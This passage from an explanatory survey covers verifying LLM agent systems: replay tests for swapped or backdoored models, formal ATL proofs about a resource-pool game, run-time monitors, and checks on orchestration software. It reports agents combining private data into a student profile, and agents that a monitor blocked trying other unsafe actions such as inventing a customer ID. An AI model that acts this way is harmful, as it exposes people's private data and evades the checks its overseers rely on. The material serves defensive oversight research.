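Replay tests whether the declared model could have generated a recorded output. This is complicated because many models give different answers to the same input, even with their randomness setting at zero. Zhou tested nine models by measuring the share of characters that matched between a model's repeated answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 98.7%, GPT-4.1 61.7% and Kimi K2.5 16.9%. Answers from different models averaged 11.4%, so by this measure Kimi's repeated answers were only slightly more alike than answers from different models.

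A single replay is therefore weak evidence. At the cut-off that best separated the same model from a different one, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43%. Repeating the test helps. If a substitute passes n independent checks, then with 99% confidence:

share of inputs on which it would fail ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

This limit is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. But the substitute has to pass every check, which is also hard for an honest model whose answers vary. A model with a 90% chance of passing each check would pass all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The formula also assumes that the test inputs resemble the agent's real work. If an agent misbehaves on one input in 10,000, 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of including such an input.

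Zhou's experiments with hidden backdoors were more encouraging. Replay detected about 99% of the altered versions of three small open models, because the training that added a backdoor also changed the models' answers to ordinary questions. Subtler alterations might be harder to detect.

How much replay can verify also depends on the agents earlier in the chain. Suppose one agent researches suppliers, a second compares them and a third places the order. If nobody can verify the second agent, replaying the third shows only that it responded properly to the comparison it received, which might be false. Zhou concludes that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks the verification of everything after it, and recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle.

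A person who replays an exchange has to see the recorded messages, which may be private. Zhou's zero-knowledge method proves that two outputs match without revealing either. It is about 690 times faster than BAID because it proves only the comparison, but someone still has to rerun the model honestly. BAID proves the whole calculation and needs no second run, but it takes two minutes per message, which would be too slow for most bargaining.

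### Why a valid identity says nothing about fair conduct

The sale of Celine's bike for $38 could pass all of these checks. Her credential would show that the agent was hers, attestation would show that it ran on Haiku, and replay might confirm that Haiku wrote the message accepting the price. None of these checks would show that Opus had sold the same bike for $65.

In Nguyen and Husain's last attack, agents with valid credentials gathered private data from two university offices and combined it into a profile of a student. A legitimate request that needed both offices would look identical to the system, so a rule that blocked the attack would also block that request. The system could only flag the request for a person to review, and that person would need to know what the data was for.

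### What a group of agents can force

A credential describes one agent, but what that agent can force on others depends on the rules of the whole system. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what agents can force. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) define it for games with a finite number of states. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and their actions together determine the next state.

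The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F x means the agents in group A can eventually make x true, whatever the others do. With G in place of F, it means they can keep x true at every step. A model checker is a program that tests whether such a formula is true of a given system.

In SovSim, the pool starts at $120 and doubles after each round, up to that amount, but collapses if less than $12 remains. A king can take everything, so ⟨⟨king⟩⟩F collapse is true from the first round. A boss can take only $30. If the workers take nothing, the pool falls to $90 and returns to $120 each round, so ⟨⟨boss⟩⟩F collapse is false.

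A model checker can reach this answer by working backward from collapse. The pool at the start of a round is always a multiple of $6. If it is $36 or less, the boss can force a collapse immediately, because taking $30 leaves at most $6. If it is $42 or $48, the boss can bring it down to $36 or less for the next round, and if it is $54, the boss can bring it down to $48. If it is $60, taking $30 leaves $30, which doubles back to $60, so the boss can force a collapse only if something else has already brought the pool below $60.

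The same method shows that the workers can guarantee a full pool survives forever by taking no more than $30 between them, since the boss's $30 then leaves at least $60. Peasants have no such guarantee against a king, who has the power to destroy the pool. But the king cannot guarantee that the pool survives either, because three peasants who take $30 each can empty it in two rounds.

### Why power does not predict conduct

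In Borah's experiments with the six main models, the pool collapsed in 16 of the 30 games with a boss. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the workers could have prevented the collapse.

The proof helps to assign responsibility. A full pool can shrink only if the agents take more than $60 in one round, and the boss can take at most $30. So in every collapse under a boss, the workers must together have taken more than $30 in at least one round when the pool was full. Someone who looked only at the boss's large withdrawals might have blamed it for the whole loss.

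A guarantee of survival also does not determine how the agents divide the money. GPT-5's workers usually took about $27 between them, close to the most they could take without risking the pool, and their boss still got the largest share.

Because ATL considers everything the other agents might do, the proof about the boss would hold whichever models played the game. Even if a designer swapped in a much stronger model, the $30 limit would still prevent the boss from destroying the pool alone. Predicting how the stronger model would behave requires experiments.

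### The limits of proof

SovSim is unusually easy to check because its pool can only be one of 17 sizes or gone. Larger systems quickly run into state explosion. Ten agents, each with ten possible states, have 10 billion combined states, and an LLM agent has far more than ten possible states.

Searching for a strategy can be even harder. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026), a strategy is a short list of rules, such as "if the pool is below $60, take nothing; otherwise take $9". If rules can use s symbols and a actions, and the strategy's complexity is at most k, the number of candidates can grow in proportion to:

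s^(k²) × a^k

With eight symbols and two actions, this is about 16,000 for k = 2 and 1.1 billion for k = 3.

Aruta and colleagues reduce the search by having an LLM propose a strategy and a model checker test it. The system was right on 92% of their benchmark problems and handled models with up to 50 states and groups of 11 agents. A mistake by the LLM cannot lead to a false certificate, because the checker rejects strategies that do not work. However, if the LLM finds no working strategy, one may still exist. The method is therefore better at proving that a group has some power than at proving that it does not. A safety claim, such as the one about the boss, usually requires proof that a group lacks some power.

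No algorithm can answer every ATL question about agents that cannot see the full state (imperfect information) but can act on everything they have observed so far (perfect recall). Dima and Ţiplea show this by turning any computer program into a game between three agents. Two of the agents can keep a certain condition true forever if and only if the program never stops. Each agent must act the same way whenever its observations have been the same, and the game uses this to make the two agents carry out the program's steps correctly. An algorithm that answered every ATL question about these games could tell for every program whether it will stop, which no algorithm can do.

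Checking particular systems may still be possible despite this result. SovSim ends after twelve rounds, so even the version with a misreporting king has a finite number of possibilities. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that checking becomes possible in general when the agents' memory has a fixed limit. An LLM can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it might meet this condition in principle, but the number of possible texts is far too large to search.

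Hierarchy can make checking easier. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) identifies systems that an algorithm can check because the agents can be ranked so that each one sees everything those below it see. An orchestrator that reads all its workers' messages comes closer to this pattern than a market where the agents belong to strangers and each knows something the others do not.

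A proof also needs an exact description of the system and of what should not happen. No one has a specification of how an LLM will respond to every message, so no one can prove in this way that it will never mislead a customer. Rules such as "treat customers fairly" are hard to express as formulas.

LLMs can translate ordinary language into formal language, but they may get the meaning wrong. A checker that works from a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better.

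### Checking messages as agents send them

Because complete proofs are hard to get, some researchers check individual messages or actions while the agents are running. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed a checker that sits between two agents bargaining over the A2A protocol. It checks, for example, that each offer has the right turn number and that the deadline has not changed. If a message breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the sender. If a message is only suspicious, the checker forwards it with a note.

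In their main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. The agents could earn 400 points in total if each took all of the good it preferred, but only 300 if they split both goods evenly. These results come from 30 trials per condition, and both conditions used structured messages:

| Model | Average share of the maximum, unchecked | Average share, checked | Standard deviation, unchecked | Standard deviation, checked |
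|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 78.2% | 15.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% | 82.8% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that checking makes outcomes less variable for both models. The evidence for this is good for the smaller model, but the difference for Scout could easily be due to chance. The checker did not clearly improve the average result for either model, and the smaller model did little better than an even split.

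The researchers also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder does best by bidding truthfully, meaning exactly what the item is worth to it, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks losing an item worth having. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the agent that valued it most. Scout's winning bids were truthful every time, but the smaller model's were truthful in only one trial (3.3%).

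An inspector who looked only at who won would have missed this difference. The untruthful bids did no harm here because the item was worth 90 to the winner and 65 to the next bidder, and the winner's bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the next bidder had offered 85, a bid of 75 would have lost. A message checker could not have caught the problem either, because it can confirm that an agent did not change its bid after submitting it but cannot check how much the item is worth to the agent's principal. Albayaydh and Zhao could measure truthfulness only because they had set the values themselves.

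Other run-time systems block dangerous actions. Dantas and colleagues report that one such system reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%. In a study of customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they often tried another unsafe action, such as inventing a customer's identification number. Both models in that study were small and may have failed many of the tasks even without the monitor.

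Offering an agent a permitted alternative seems to work better than only blocking its actions. A system called Agent-C changes an agent's output during generation so that the next action follows the rules. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

These systems mostly monitor one agent at a time. Dantas and colleagues compare seven and find that none fully addresses interactions between agents.

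### Verifying the software around the model

The software that connects agents often has a fixed structure, so it is easier to verify than an LLM. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks diagrams of the order in which agents and tools can act. It found structural faults in 27% of the 18 workflows it checked, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. It can check a diagram with 5,000 points in under a second, but only if the designers fixed the steps in advance, so it cannot check a plan that an agent makes up as it works.

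Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, verifies how agents share data. Suppose a flight agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking request. Meanwhile, the traveller changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books the old date, although every program has worked as designed. Some of Paliskara and colleagues' assistants made a similar mistake when they placed orders before reading their messages.

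Khan wrote software to detect or prevent four kinds of error like this, and a proof checker confirmed 274 statements about its design and running code. One method discards work based on outdated data, which increased the amount of text the models processed by about 8% on one task. Another locks the data while an agent is using it, which raised the amount to up to 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

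Khan ran live tests of what happens when a supervising agent withdraws a plan that other agents have already started to use. The verified software prevented the resulting error in all 120 such sessions. The tests covered three model families, but these sessions came from only two, because the supervisor in the third never withdrew a plan.

The proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Some commercial systems meet this condition by saving each output and reusing it if they repeat a step. If a model doesn't meet the condition, Khan's detector can miss errors, and Zhou's replay results suggest that many models would not meet it without saved outputs. The proofs also cover only the shared data, so a flight agent that reads the right date may still pay too much for the ticket.
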